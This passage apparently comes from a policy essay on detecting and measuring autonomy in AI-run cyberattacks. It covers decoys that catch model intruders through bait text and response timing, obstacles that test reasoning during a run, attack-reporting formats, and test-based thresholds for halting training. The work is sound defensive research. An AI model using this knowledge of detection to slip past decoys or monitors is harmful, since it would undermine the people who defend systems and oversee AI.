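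Besides watching for a pattern, a decoy can contain text that a language model would probably react to and a person or simple script would ignore. It can also measure how quickly the intruder responds to something unexpected. A fast, sensible response to an odd message suggests a model, while a slow one could come from a person or from a model waiting for approval.

These tests detect a model, but they don't show how many of its choices came from its framework. To measure that, the decoy would need an obstacle that no framework author could have foreseen, such as a password that works only when combined with a clue from another machine. An intruder that gets past it within seconds almost certainly worked out how during the run, probably without a person's help. An intruder that fails may have a weak model or a rigid framework, and the test can't distinguish the two. Changing the obstacle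 for each visitor would keep framework authors from adding the answer to their code.

A decoy that poses as a company's server receives the attacker's finished commands, as any other victim would. Symantec's decoy posed as an AI service and received the instructions meant for a model, so Symantec briefly saw roughly what an AI provider would see of an attack. An investigator could follow one attacker from instruction to command only if the attacker fell for both kinds of decoy.

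Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose a common format for reporting AI attacks and an international exchange where providers, cloud companies and others could pool what they see. The format would be more useful for judging autonomy if it had separate entries for the operator's messages, the approvals, the framework's version and any changes made to the framework for the victim. Without those entries, readers might not be able to tell what people had done in an attack reported as "autonomous". Better reporting still wouldn't always show who was behind an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts, and note that it is hard to trace who is behind an action at that scale.

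Tests are a better basis than incidents for a threshold that halts training. Two of the five rules, the command-line rule and the two-result rule, require a run under conditions that attackers have no reason to create. A developer can create those conditions and keep the full record. The remaining difficulty is trusting the developer's result, since the developer would have to stop training if the model passed. An outside tester could check the result if the developer handed over the prompts, the exact tool versions, the time and computing limits, every human message and all runs, including failed ones.
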